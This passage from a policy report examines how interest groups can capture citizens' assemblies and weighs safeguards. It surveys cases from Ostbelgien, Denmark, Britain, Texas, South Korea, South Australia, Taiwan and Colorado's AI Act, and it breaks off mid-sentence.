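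Hendriks prefers smaller changes. In New South Wales, one committee handled the process and another represented the interest groups, which made the groups feel shut out, so she suggests combining the two committees. Groups could also respond to the citizens' report and bring ordinary members to testify alongside their professional representatives. She hopes for what a review of her book calls "strategic deliberators", advocates who follow the rules of deliberation for as long as doing so serves their cause. This is a realistic aim, but by definition such advocates will abandon deliberation when it no longer helps them.

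### Are people chosen by lot easier to capture?

Interest groups can discredit a forum by withdrawing from it, but to capture it they have to steer it. Theorists disagree about whether people chosen by lot are more vulnerable to capture than elected politicians. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh, who proposed a randomly selected upper house of parliament in 2021, thinks they are less vulnerable, mainly because they have no campaigns to fund and no political careers to protect.

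Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick (2021) reply that a politician's career gives them a reason to refuse a bribe or a bad argument from a friend. Voters can punish a politician who gives in, but members of a citizens' forum, who will never face an election, have nothing comparable to lose. Lachlan Umbers (2021) adds that few people will know who the members are, so nobody is likely to notice what they do.

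How much this matters depends on how well elections deter capture. They deter it only if voters find out about it, and business lobbying works best on the technical questions that voters ignore. On such questions, an elected politician may be hardly more accountable than a randomly selected citizen.

Landa and Pevnick's other argument is harder to answer. They argue that ordinary people can deliberate well about a complicated subject only with help from officials, experts and facilitators, each of whom has a chance to steer them. A lobbyist who cannot influence a hundred strangers may only need to influence the person who writes their briefing. Junius cites indirect evidence from Susan Miller, Jill Nicholson-Crotty and Sean Nicholson-Crotty (2011), who found that shorter term limits in the lower chambers of American state legislatures moved power from legislators to organised interest groups.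 This suggests that inexperienced people may depend more on lobbyists, even if they have fewer obligations to them.

Equality among members also gives less protection against capture than it seems to when a forum requires a large majority. Suppose an assembly of 50 needs 40 votes to adopt a recommendation and 43 members support it. An opponent can block it by winning over four of them. This favours interests that want to keep the current law, as established industries often do, because they can succeed by persuading a handful of members rather than most of the assembly.

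Both sides in this theoretical dispute mainly discuss lawmaking bodies chosen by lot. Most mini-publics only advise, so interest groups have less reason to capture them, and few cases exist that could test either view.

### The Ostbelgien model

The best available test is in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking community of about 80,000 people in eastern Belgium. It has its own parliament, with powers over subjects such as health and education. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in *The Ostbelgien Model*, trace the experiment to a group of local politicians who wanted to make citizens' assemblies a regular part of government. Parliament adopted the scheme in February 2019 and divided the work among three bodies:

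- A Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former assembly members, chooses the topics, experts and facilitators. Members serve for 18 months, and new ones replace a third of them every six months.
- Citizens' assemblies of 25 to 50 residents, also chosen by lot, each deliberate on one topic. They adopt recommendations by consensus or by a four-fifths majority.
- A Permanent Secretariat of parliamentary civil servants handles the organisation. The Council oversees it.

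The assemblies cannot make law, because the Belgian constitution reserves that power for parliament and the government. But parliament must discuss each report with the people who wrote it and publicly justify any rejection, so lobbyists have more reason to take an interest in these assemblies than in most mini-publics. One of the designers told Junius that they gave the Council control of the agenda because the stage before citizens deliberate is especially vulnerable to manipulation from above.

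Junius set out the points where a powerful group might steer a forum and then, between March and May 2023, interviewed 17 people involved in the model: two designers, four Council members, ten assembly members and one parliamentary administrator.

| Stage | How an outside interest might steer it | What the interviews suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Before: topic and purpose | Secure a favourable question, or a forum held for show | The Council decides formally but often follows the Secretariat |
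| During: experts | Influence who speaks, or what they say | The Secretariat proposes a list, which the Council has always accepted |
| During: facilitators | Guide the discussion subtly | A single private consultant led the sessions |
| During: members | Offer favours or apply pressure | Members thought this inefficient, because each is one among many |
| After: selective adoption | Persuade politicians to drop unwelcome recommendations | Many members trusted politicians to choose the best ones |
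| After: implementation | Encourage officials to reinterpret vague wording | Officials said they often had to make political choices |

Most of the weaknesses stem from the Secretariat's role. The Council meets once a month and its members receive only a small payment, so they handed much of their work to the Secretariat, including checking whether parliament had carried out the recommendations. One member admitted that it would be very hard for the Council to discover whether the Secretariat had manipulated the choice of experts. The administrator felt uneasy about "how much subtle power we hold" and was glad that parliament was watching as well.

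The scheme's difficult start probably encouraged this dependence. According to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Das Ostbelgien-Modell*, the German version of the five-year review, citizens and staff had to work out the procedure largely without a guide, and the pandemic disrupted the first three rounds.

Oversight was also weak after each assembly finished. Many members were too tired to return and present their recommendations to parliament, and those who did were mostly older, highly educated men. The local press rarely covered the recommendations, so a politician could reject one for a poor reason and few people would know.

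One check did work when assembly members and visiting academics complained that a facilitator was steering too much, and the organisers replaced him after a meeting with everyone involved. Junius thinks this shows the value of having several bodies that can watch one another. However, the members saw the problem as a poor fit between the facilitator and the group, not as an attempt at capture. The Council can also ask parliament to remove a member who has a conflict of interest, but it has never done so.

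The study measures how people perceive the threat of capture, not how often capture happens. None of the 17 interviewees reported deliberate manipulation, but that is only weakly reassuring, because most had never thought about the possibility before Junius asked. People who do not expect manipulation are unlikely to notice it, especially if it is as subtle as a slightly unbalanced list of speakers. The interviewees were also a small convenience sample from a small community, where members described politicians as people like themselves. A national assembly on an industry worth billions would face much greater pressure.

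### How far can a facilitator shift the result?

A field experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa, suggests how much discussion leaders can influence a forum's results. In 2004, when the country expected to become an oil producer, it held a national forum at which people met in their communities to discuss economic priorities. Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu randomly assigned leaders to the meetings. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (2006), they report that on many questions the choice of leader accounted for more than a third of the variation in results between meetings.

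Suppose support for a policy varies between meetings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and leaders account for a third of the variance. The total variance is 225, so the leaders' share is 75, which gives a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. Replacing an average leader with one who is one standard deviation more favourable would then raise support by almost nine points. In a forum that requires four-fifths support, that could move a proposal from 75 per cent to 84 per cent, enough for it to pass.

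The researchers did not ask the leaders to manipulate anyone, so the experiment measures how much ordinary differences between leaders matter. Someone who set out to steer a meeting might have more influence. But the meetings lacked a mini-public's lottery, days of evidence and balanced experts, and those features could make members harder to lead.

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), Paolo Spada and James Vreeland ran an experiment with moderators who deliberately departed from neutrality. Junius cites it together with the São Tomé experiment as evidence that facilitators can manipulate a discussion in very subtle ways. Both experiments suggest that organisers should not rely on one person, though neither shows that facilitators in real mini-publics manipulate discussions. If an assembly has ten tables and assigns facilitators to them at random, one biased facilitator affects a tenth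 of the conversations, and that table will stand out from the rest. Ostbelgien had only one consultant, so it could not make this comparison.

### Who chooses the organisers?

The people who hire facilitators and experts have a wider influence, and they are often appointed by the commissioning body. The prime minister chooses the chair and secretary of Ireland's citizens' assemblies. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians*, points out that this conflicts with the OECD's advice that the organising team be at arm's length from the government. Some critics also worry that Irish chairs shape the results through their choice of experts.

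Civil servants who worked on the assemblies reasonably replied to Saintraint and her colleague Jane Suiter that the public already trusts them to run core institutions, so running an assembly should not be controversial. They added that hiring a company would cause other problems, because Ireland lacks specialist firms and using British contractors would be politically sensitive. Saintraint also credits successive chairs and secretaries with improving the process from within, for example by winning payment for members and taking over the selection process from outside contractors.

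Commercial operators are not necessarily more independent than civil servants. Lucy Parry and Nicole Curato interviewed 62 people who work with mini-publics in several roles. Curato writes in *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies* that some operators felt they had to accept projects with too little time or a predetermined outcome, because refusing could threaten their organisation's finances. Other interviewees described commissioning bodies that narrowed the question or restricted the choice of experts. Operators who hope for another contract have little reason to object, and the same problem arises when AI companies pay for forums about AI.

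In Ireland, the strongest political control comes even earlier, when the government decides whether to hold an assembly at all. Saintraint writes that the current government has chosen not to. Bargaining between politicians has also shaped the agenda, as when an independent member of parliament made an assembly on abortion a condition of supporting a minority government. This is ordinary politics, and it would count as capture only if a powerful group had used the process against the public's interest. But the government's control does mean that a group with influence over the governing parties could stop an assembly from ever meeting, without having to manipulate anyone taking part.

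### Which safeguards are likely to help?

Separate oversight bodies have the most support from actual cases, since Ostbelgien's led to a facilitator being replaced. But they need their own time and staff. A council that meets once a month and relies on the Secretariat for information can respond to complaints but is unlikely to find a problem that nobody has reported. Parry and Curato also recommend independent oversight, and it would be most useful if the overseers could commission their own checks.

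Organisers can also publish how they chose the witnesses, including who nominated each one and why they rejected others. This takes little work and lets a group that feels excluded make a specific complaint. It helps only if somebody reads the list, and the lack of press interest in Ostbelgien suggests that journalists may not. Rival interest groups are more likely to check, because each has a strong motive to spot the other's allies.

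Disclosure rules usually cover contacts between lobbyists and forum members. In New South Wales they would not have covered the lobbying that mattered, because the companies went to the premier and the minister. A useful register would include contacts with the commissioning body, the organisers and the experts, and would run until the government had responded to the report. It would still miss secret payments, but most lobbying is legal and the people involved have less reason to hide it.

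Rotation gives a lobbyist less time to build a relationship with any one member, but members also leave just as they are learning how the system works, while the permanent staff remain. Ostbelgien's staggered terms are a sensible compromise, since two-thirds of the Council stays on at each change. Even so, the Secretariat became the most influential body, so rotating the citizens without also watching the staff may just lead lobbyists to target the staff instead.

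Parry and Curato suggest giving participants some say over the agenda and the experts. That makes it harder for a commissioning body to present only its allies, but it helps little if members lack the time to use it. Ostbelgien's Council trusted the Secretariat to do most of the work and always accepted its list of experts. Members would have a more meaningful choice if opposing groups could add names to the list, and if members could call more witnesses after hearing the first ones disagree.

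None of these measures deals with a boycott. The New South Wales organisers had no agreed plan for one, so they improvised. It would be better to announce in advance that a group may send a witness or a written statement, and that if it does neither, an independent advocate will present its case while the other witnesses speak as planned. This would discourage boycotts by making a boycotted forum more credible. In the earlier example, if the jury's recommendation added 18 points to the chance of the law even when the company stayed away, the company would do better to testify, because its loss from staying away would be 16.2 points instead of 4.5. The evidence for all these safeguards comes from case studies, interviews and reasoning about incentives, so their effect on capture is still unknown.

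### Should randomly selected citizens oversee officials instead?

The political theorist Samuel Bagg proposes a different use of the lottery in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2024). He agrees with the critics that when citizens make policy, the people who assist them have too much discretion. A question such as how to regulate a new technology is so open that somebody must first decide which problems, options and experts to consider, and elites can influence each of those decisions.

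Bagg would instead create citizen oversight juries with narrow, well-defined tasks in areas where elected politicians have a conflict of interest. For example, a jury might decide whether a set of electoral boundaries unfairly favours the party that drew them, or whether an official broke the rules by ruling on a former employer's application. Jurors would not design policy, so their staff would have fewer chances to steer them. The juries would also make better use of the lottery's main advantage, which is that the people it selects have no stake in protecting the officials concerned.

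An oversight jury would still depend on other people to choose its cases and on investigators to collect the evidence. If politicians controlled either step, they could protect themselves by keeping awkward cases away from the jury. The jury would also not help settle what the rules for a new technology should be, although it might make the officials who write and enforce them harder to capture.

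Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council already gives citizens chosen by lot a supervisory role, but its members passed much of the work to the civil servants they were supposed to supervise. Members have to track many recommendations over years in their spare time, which one of them described as a full-time job. Bagg's narrower design might avoid this problem, because a jury with a single case, evidence from both sides and a date for its verdict would have much less reason to delegate the work.

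## What has deliberation changed in decisions on earlier technologies?

A citizens' forum can avoid capture by vested interests without affecting policy if the government would have made the same decision anyway. Six well-known cases on gene technology, electricity, nuclear power and ride-hailing allow a rough version of Vrydagh's test, which compares what decision-makers wanted before the public deliberated with what they did afterwards. Deliberation seems to have mattered most in South Korea and South Australia, where political leaders changed course on nuclear projects. Its effect is much harder to establish in Denmark, although advocates often cite the Danish conferences as a success.

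### Gene technology in Denmark

In 1987 the Danish parliament was deciding how to spend 500 million kroner on biotechnology research. The drug maker Novo, the brewer Carlsberg and the country's main sugar company all hoped to use gene technology commercially. The environmental group NOAH wanted parliament to reserve the money for research with no immediate commercial value.

That spring the Danish Board of Technology held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The government had not asked for the conference's advice. In a later debate, the education minister recalled that parliament had created the Board in 1985 against the votes of the governing parties (Folketinget, 1988).

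Consensus conferences do not usually end in a vote, so there are no figures to compare with parliament's decision. Elisabeth Bruun Olesen, a left-wing member of parliament who opposed the research programme, said the participants had disagreed about gene technology but shared a sense of doubt after hearing many questions that neither researchers nor industry could answer.

Goodin and Dryzek credit the Danish conferences of the late 1980s with persuading parliament to exclude genetically modified animals from the programme and to ban the irradiation of all food except dry spices. The dates make the claim about animals doubtful. Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), a committee report of 7 May, ruled out funding for the genetic manipulation of humans and higher animals, except for animal experiments at the level of cells. Olesen said on 21 May that the Board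 had "just" held its conference. If the panel met after 7 May, it met too late to cause the exclusion.

Another speaker that day, the Social Democrat Jytte Hilden, attributed the exclusion partly to the time that politicians had had to discuss the programme. In her speech, recorded in Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1987), she also said that the thought of fantasy animals had terrified audiences at countless meetings around the country.

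Danish policy was also already cautious. A 1986 law had banned the release of genetically engineered organisms unless the environment minister approved it "in special cases", according to The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release*. Parliament would therefore probably have restricted the animal research even without the conference, which was one of several signs of public unease.

The clearest reaction to a Danish panel came from the drug company Novo Nordisk. In 1992 a panel criticised the idea of redesigning animals to withstand existing farming conditions, but supported genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. Goodin and Dryzek report that the company then reconsidered its research strategy and focused on work the public was more likely to accept, such as using animals to produce drugs for severe illnesses. As a drug company, it may have preferred that market anyway, but its response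 suggests that a panel can influence an industry without a new law.

The Board organised more than 20 consensus conferences before the government dissolved it in 2011, according to Participedia. A private foundation took over its work.

### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, a government advisory body, recommended holding what became Britain's 2003 GM Nation? debate. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, agreed to sponsor it alongside a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits. An independent board with members from across the range of opinion oversaw the debate. The government pledged to consider lay views as well as expert advice (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*).

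Companies such as Monsanto and Bayer wanted to sell genetically modified (GM) seed to British farmers. Organic farmers feared that pollen from GM fields would contaminate their crops, and Friends of the Earth campaigned for a ban. Goodin and Dryzek write that supporters of GM food within the government had hoped the public debate would endorse it.

*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) estimates that 20,000 people attended the open meetings. Anyone could also fill in a feedback form. The organisers recruited another 77 people, who were not already involved in the issue, into ten small groups. Each group met twice, and its members spent the two weeks between meetings reading about GM crops and keeping diaries. Just after the debate, the polling company MORI surveyed a representative sample of the public (Ipsos, *GM Food*).

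| Source | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Open feedback forms | About 36,500, self-selected | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain |
| Recruited groups | 77, from a range of backgrounds | Opposed early commercial planting, but preferred delay to abandonment |
| National survey | 1,363, representative | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither |

The questions differed, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but outright opposition was clearly more common among the people who chose to take part. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* adds that most members of the recruited groups had no fixed position at first. After two weeks, they were more convinced that GM technology could have medical benefits. Learning more also made them more worried about its risks, especially to long-term health, but they did not become campaigners for a ban.

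The journalist Michael McCarthy reported that the biotechnology industry's trade body, the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, had accused campaign groups of capturing the open debate by orchestrating nearly 80 per cent of the feedback forms. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected the accusation.

An extract from the official report, reproduced in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), describes a check of 200 written answers. Three people had copied out the same list of questions, and the organisers found no other sign of coordination. This makes mass copying unlikely, but the check would have missed a campaign that urged supporters to answer in their own words. The recruited groups are better evidence of what uncommitted people thought, because campaigners could not fill them with supporters.

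Beckett announced the government's decision to Parliament in March 2004 (Hansard, 2004). The government opposed commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape varieties tested in large farm trials, because the weedkillers used with them affected wildlife. It accepted GM maize in principle, provided that growers managed it as in the trials or in another way that did not harm the environment. The company would also have to monitor changes in weedkiller use on ordinary maize, because the European Union was phasing out atrazine, which many conventional growers relied on.

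When an opposition politician asked why the government had held a debate only to ignore the public, Beckett replied that the advisers who proposed the debate had never intended it to be a referendum. She also promised legally backed rules to separate GM crops from others, and consultation on a scheme to compensate non-GM farmers, which the GM industry would have to fund.

No commercial planting followed. Bayer, the only company authorised to grow GM maize in Britain, abandoned the variety, Chardon LL, on 31 March. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports that the company said unspecified conditions and open-ended delay would make the five-year-old variety unprofitable. A minister replied that the government had always meant to let the market decide, and that its own study had predicted little short-term commercial benefit.

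The result was close to what the recruited groups had wanted, but the debate probably had little influence on it. The farm trials explain the decisions on beet and rape, and scientific concerns explain both formal conditions on maize. The debate may have made ministers more willing to promise rules on separation and compensation, which added to the uncertainty Bayer complained about, but the advisory commission had also recommended a code of practice to separate the crops. Goodin and Dryzek argue that the debate stopped the government from moving policy in a pro-GM direction, but the government still approved the maize in principle, despite the public's opposition to early planting.

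### The Texas electricity polls

Eight Texas electricity companies sponsored deliberative polls of their customers between 1996 and 1998 to meet a legal duty to consult the public about future power supplies. Customers could support new fossil-fuel plants, renewable energy, conservation or buying power from elsewhere. Environmental and consumer groups helped check the briefing materials, which gave critics of the companies some control over what customers read.

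On average across the eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay a little more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent after deliberation, and for energy conservation from 43 to 73 per cent. But in the early polls, after deliberating, fewer people named renewables as the option to pursue first, and many switched to conservation. They seem to have moved from a general liking for wind and solar power to seeing them as part of a mix.

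People may also say they would pay and then not do it. When American electricity companies offer green power as an option, usually only a few per cent of customers sign up. The poll answers can still be sincere because, by Olson's reasoning about collective action, someone can sensibly support a charge that every customer pays while refusing to pay it alone.

The companies began to include renewable energy in their plans and spread the cost across all customers. In 1999 the Texas legislature passed a law that opened the electricity market to competition and required retailers to get about 3 per cent of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. Texas reached the target several years early and became the leading American state for wind power.

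Fishkin, who designed the polls, says legislators used the results to justify the requirement. A more cautious government-sponsored report, *Listening to Customers* (Lehr et al., 2003), concludes that the polls were not solely responsible for it. The polls gave advocates of renewable energy evidence that customers would pay for it, which the advocates had long argued but could not prove.

The law also had other causes. In *The Great Texas Wind Rush* (2013), Kate Galbraith and Asher Price recount that Governor George W. Bush told the state's chief electricity regulator in 1996 that he liked wind power. The energy company Enron, which wanted a competitive market in Texas, bought a wind business the following year. Texas also had strong winds, cheap land and a federal tax credit for wind farms. Without the polls, Texas would probably still have built many wind farms, but the legislature might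 not have required them so early.

The companies that sponsored the Texas polls had little reason to fear the result. They were regulated monopolies at the time and could normally recover approved investments from their customers, so building wind farms their customers had endorsed was less risky than guessing what the regulator would accept. The polls show that an industry sponsor can act on informed public opinion, but not that it would do so if the public wanted something that reduced its profits.

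### South Korea's unfinished reactors

During South Korea's 2017 presidential campaign, Moon Jae-in promised to cancel two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, and phase out nuclear power. When he took office in May, the reactors were almost 30 per cent complete and had cost about 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). In June the government paused construction and said a citizens' forum would decide.

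The state-owned nuclear company, its suppliers and its workers wanted to finish the reactors, as did some local residents who expected jobs and payments. Anti-nuclear groups wanted to stop them and saw the vote as a first step towards closing the whole industry. A former Supreme Court judge chaired the committee that ran the process, and both camps could object to its proposed members. Each camp wrote its case for the briefing book and had equal time to present it. They argued repeatedly over the rules and at times threatened to withdraw, but both stayed to the end.

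The committee surveyed about 20,000 people and drew 500 participants from those willing to attend, matching them to the population on sex, age and their initial view of the reactors. They studied for a month, and 471 completed a final three-day meeting in October. The committee's final report gives the participants' views at the start and end:

| View on the reactors | First survey | Final survey |
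|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| Stop construction | 27.6% | 40.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | – |

Both sides gained support, but resumption gained a net 22.9 of the 35.8 undecided points, or nearly two-thirds. Deliberation produced a 19-point majority for resumption among people who had heard both cases, well outside the survey's 3.6-point margin of error, but it did not produce a consensus.

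In the final survey, 53.2 per cent of the same participants wanted the country to reduce nuclear power overall, 35.5 per cent wanted to maintain it and 9.7 per cent wanted to expand it. These answers are compatible with the vote on the reactors, since a person can want fewer nuclear plants in the long run and still think it wasteful to abandon two that are partly built.

Within days, the government accepted the result and allowed construction to resume. It also confirmed that it would cancel plans for six more reactors and would not extend the lives of older ones. Supporters of nuclear power complained that the committee had gone beyond its remit by asking about general policy.

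Moon had publicly promised the opposite on the two reactors, so this decision is strong evidence that the forum mattered. A more cynical explanation is that he had realised how expensive and legally awkward cancellation would be and wanted a respectable way to break the promise. But when the government agreed to follow the forum's verdict, it could not be sure what that would be, because more than a third of participants were undecided at first. Even if the cynical explanation is right, the forum made the reversal easier. By contrast, the government already wanted the general phase-out, so the vote gave it support but probably did not change the government's plans.

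The forum settled a single construction decision, but general nuclear policy continued to depend on who won elections. A later president, Yoon Suk-yeol, campaigned against the phase-out and abandoned it in 2022.

### Foreign nuclear waste in South Australia

In 2015 the South Australian government, led by Labor premier Jay Weatherill, set up a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, to advise on whether the state should do more in the nuclear industry. The commission, led by former state governor Kevin Scarce, recommended in May 2016 that the state pursue a facility to store and bury used nuclear fuel from other countries. It estimated that the facility could earn A$257 billion over its life, at a cost of A$145 billion.

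The government therefore had a financial interest in the plan, as did mining and engineering firms that might build the facility and foreign electricity companies with waste to dispose of. Conservation groups and many Aboriginal communities opposed it. Some of these communities had lived with contamination from British nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s.

A first citizens' jury of about 50 people chose the issues that South Australia should discuss. A second jury of about 350, which the newDemocracy Foundation recruited by lottery, met for six days in October and November 2016. The government asked this jury under what circumstances, if any, the state could take other countries' nuclear waste. Two-thirds of the jurors said it should not do so under any circumstances, while the other third were willing to continue on certain conditions. The majority cited the lack of Aboriginal consent,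 weak evidence for the economic forecast and distrust of the government's ability to manage such a project.

Each side accused the other of bias. Opponents had criticised the royal commission for relying heavily on advisers who favoured nuclear power, and pointed out that two of the consultants behind its economic forecast had links to an association that promoted shared international waste sites. After the verdict, supporters of the plan complained that the jury had heard too many hostile witnesses and that opponents had been more eager to volunteer.

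Both complaints have some merit. The consultants' links gave jurors a reason to want a second opinion, though they do not make the forecast wrong. A lottery among volunteers can attract people with strong views, and the organisers, unlike those in South Korea, did not balance the jury by members' initial positions. But recruitment bias would have to be very large to explain a two-to-one majority, and some of the jury's main objections concerned facts anyone could check, such as the lack of a customer committed to paying for the service.

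Premier Weatherill did not accept the verdict immediately. In mid-November he proposed to keep considering the idea and eventually hold a referendum, in which affected Aboriginal communities would have a veto. But the Liberal opposition had withdrawn its support soon after the verdict, and a project that would last for generations needed the backing of both main parties. In June 2017 Weatherill said that the plan was dead.

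People still disagree about whether abandoning the plan to import waste was right. Supporters of the plan argued that a few hundred people had ended the investigation before the state knew whether the business would work. Opponents replied that those who wanted to import the waste bore the burden of proof, and that the government had promised to listen.

The jury probably brought the plan's end forward, though the plan might well have failed later anyway because it also needed changes to the law, federal approval, a site and paying customers. Before the jury met, the premier was interested and the opposition had not ruled the plan out. Within about a week of the jury's report, the plan had lost the political agreement it depended on. In Vrydagh's terms, this is "inhibiting" influence. It came through party competition, because the verdict made it safer for the Liberals to oppose the premier.

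### Taiwan and Uber

Taiwan's vTaiwan process did not use a lottery. Volunteers from g0v, a group of programmers who build tools for public use, developed it with the minister Jaclyn Tsai after mass protests in 2014 over a trade agreement with China. In 2015 they used it to discuss UberX, a service in which drivers without taxi licences carried paying passengers. Taxi drivers faced strict rules and lost income to Uber, while Uber's passengers liked its prices and service. The transport ministry considered UberX illegal.

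The online stage used Polis, a program that maps opinions:

1. A participant writes a short statement, such as "Drivers should have passenger insurance".
2. Other participants agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply, so they have no way to start an argument.
3. The program records the votes in a table with one row per person and one column per statement. It then places people who voted alike near each other on a map and divides them into groups.
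4. It highlights the statements that divide the groups and those that most people in every group support.

Suppose 900 passengers and 100 taxi drivers take part and form two groups. A simple count of votes would favour the passengers. Newer versions of Polis reduce this advantage by multiplying the share of each group that agrees with a statement, roughly as follows:

| Statement | Passengers who agree | Taxi drivers who agree | Everyone who agrees | Score across groups |
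|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private drivers should need no special licence | 85% | 10% | 77.5% | 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.09 |
| Every driver should have passenger insurance | 75% | 80% | 75.5% | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 |

The first statement has slightly more support overall, but the second scores far higher because both groups accept it. This scoring also limits what a company can achieve by asking thousands of customers to vote, since they would enlarge one group without winning over the other. The company could still block statements it disliked, because low support in one group reduces the score.

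Over about four weeks, participants in the Uber discussion separated into camps for and against UberX, then wrote statements that appealed to both. According to the organisers, 95 per cent agreed that the government should use the dispute to push taxi companies towards Uber's quality of service. Participants also broadly agreed on insurance, registration and fair competition. Officials, taxi representatives and Uber then discussed these points at a public meeting streamed online. Uber said it would help its drivers get professional licences and share details of its insurance.

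The government introduced a new category of taxi in 2016. These cars did not have to be yellow, and passengers could book them through an app, see the fare in advance and rate the driver. Drivers needed a professional licence, and the cars needed proper registration and insurance. The scheme fitted the points of agreement well, since it gave passengers much of what they liked about Uber without exempting drivers from the rules.

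Uber did not adopt the scheme at first and kept using unlicensed private drivers. The legislature raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million (about $800,000), and Uber suspended its service in February 2017. It returned two months later using cars and drivers from rental companies, which taxi drivers saw as a way around the taxi rules. In 2019 the transport ministry restricted that arrangement, despite protests by Uber's drivers, and Uber moved its business to licensed taxis. Full compliance took four years and depended on penalties rather than on what the company had said at the public meeting.

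The ministry would probably have required licences and insurance without vTaiwan, since existing law already did, but it might not have modernised the taxi rules at the same time. vTaiwan seems to have helped turn a dispute about banning Uber into one about the terms on which anyone could offer a similar service. Its participants were volunteers who used the internet and cared about the subject, so their agreement cannot be taken as the whole public's. Taiwan chose participants at random for its 2024 assembly on fraudulent online advertising.

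### How do the cases compare?

We cannot calculate a success rate for public deliberation from these six cases, because they are famous partly for coinciding with important decisions. Researchers are much less likely to study a forum whose report nobody read. The New South Wales jury on bottle deposits is an example of a forum that seems to have had little influence. Goodin and Dryzek cite a report that the premier promised the drinks industry in advance not to introduce a law, whatever the jury recommended.

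| Case | What decision-makers wanted beforehand | What happened | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1987 | To fund biotechnology, under already strict rules | No funding for modified animals | Probably |
| Britain, 2003 | To allow some GM crops, in parts of government | Approval for one crop, which its owner abandoned | Probably |
| Texas, 1996–1998 | A plan that regulators would accept | More renewable energy, then a legal requirement | Partly, but perhaps later |
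| South Korea, 2017 | To cancel two reactors | Construction resumed | Uncertain, but less likely |
| South Australia, 2016 | To explore importing nuclear waste | Plan abandoned | Perhaps, but later |
| Taiwan, 2015 | To make Uber obey transport law | New rules for app-based taxis | Partly |

The forums did not consistently favour or oppose business. The nuclear industry won the vote on the South Korean reactors but lost the one in South Australia, and the Texas companies were comfortable with the outcome of the forums they had paid for. This counts against the drinks companies' assumption in New South Wales that citizens will treat an industry as a villain. It also means that reducing lobbyists' influence would not always produce the policies their critics want.

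The two forums with the clearest influence each answered a question about one project before the government had irreversibly committed itself. Journalists and opposition parties could easily see whether the government had followed the answer. In Britain the public gave a general message of caution, which ministers could claim to respect while approving a crop. But a narrow question gives more power to whoever writes it, and South Korea's experience suggests that a clear verdict on one project may do little to settle the wider policy.

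In Britain and Taiwan, much depended on details that officials and companies worked out after the public deliberation had ended, such as the conditions for growing maize and the definition of a rental car. Culpepper argues that business usually has the most influence over technical rules of this kind. Taiwan's government changed the rules twice and threatened large fines, which got Uber to do what it had said it would. Without these measures, the 2015 agreement would have had little effect on how Uber operated.

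## What has happened when the public deliberated on AI?

Since 2022, thousands of people have taken part in organised deliberations about AI, mostly at the invitation of universities and AI companies. Few of these forums had a formal role in a decision, so we learn more from them about what informed people want from AI than about whether deliberation can withstand lobbying. The closest to a direct comparison is Colorado, where members of the public deliberated on the state's AI law in the same months that organised interests were negotiating its replacement.

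### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The main purpose of the law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), is to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system unlawfully treats people differently because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability.

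The Act required both developers of the systems and deployers, such as the employers and banks that use them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's likely effects and report any discrimination they found to the state attorney general. People could correct inaccurate data about themselves and appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Only the attorney general could enforce the Act.

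Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill with reservations. Simon recounts in *Colorado's AI Act* that a month later Polis, the attorney general and the bill's sponsors called for changes in a letter. An attempt to amend the Act failed in spring 2025, so Polis added the Act to the agenda of a special session on the state budget, which opened on 21 August.

Legislators introduced four competing bills, ranging from near-total repeal to a rewrite by Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Act's original sponsor. Simon cites an analysis of state records by the news site Axios Denver, which found that more than 100 companies and organisations had hired about 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill, in a state with 100 legislators.

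The two sides nearly reached a compromise, but it broke down over liability. Rodriguez's bill would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so the state could have collected a whole penalty from either one. If a landlord's screening software discriminated against tenants, the software company might have had to pay all of a $100,000 penalty even if the landlord was 80 per cent to blame. The bill originally protected companies in some circumstances, but Rodriguez removed that protection during the Senate debate and the industry turned against the bill. He then withdrew the whole liability clause, but it was too late to save the deal. The legislature only postponed the Act's start date, from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

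Simon called this a poor result for the industry, because every duty in the Act had survived. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) argued that the delay gave companies another legislative session to weaken or repeal the law. Oduro was a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, which wanted to keep the protections. The events of 2026 confirmed Oduro's view.

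### Two discussions of the same law

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on the Act's provisions that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in October 2025. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, the rights of consumers, and the legal responsibilities of developers and deployers. Disagreement over those responsibilities had caused the August compromise to fail.

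The Colorado sample was too small to settle a close question. If about half of each group supports a proposal, chance alone can easily produce a gap between 52 participants and 67 controls of up to

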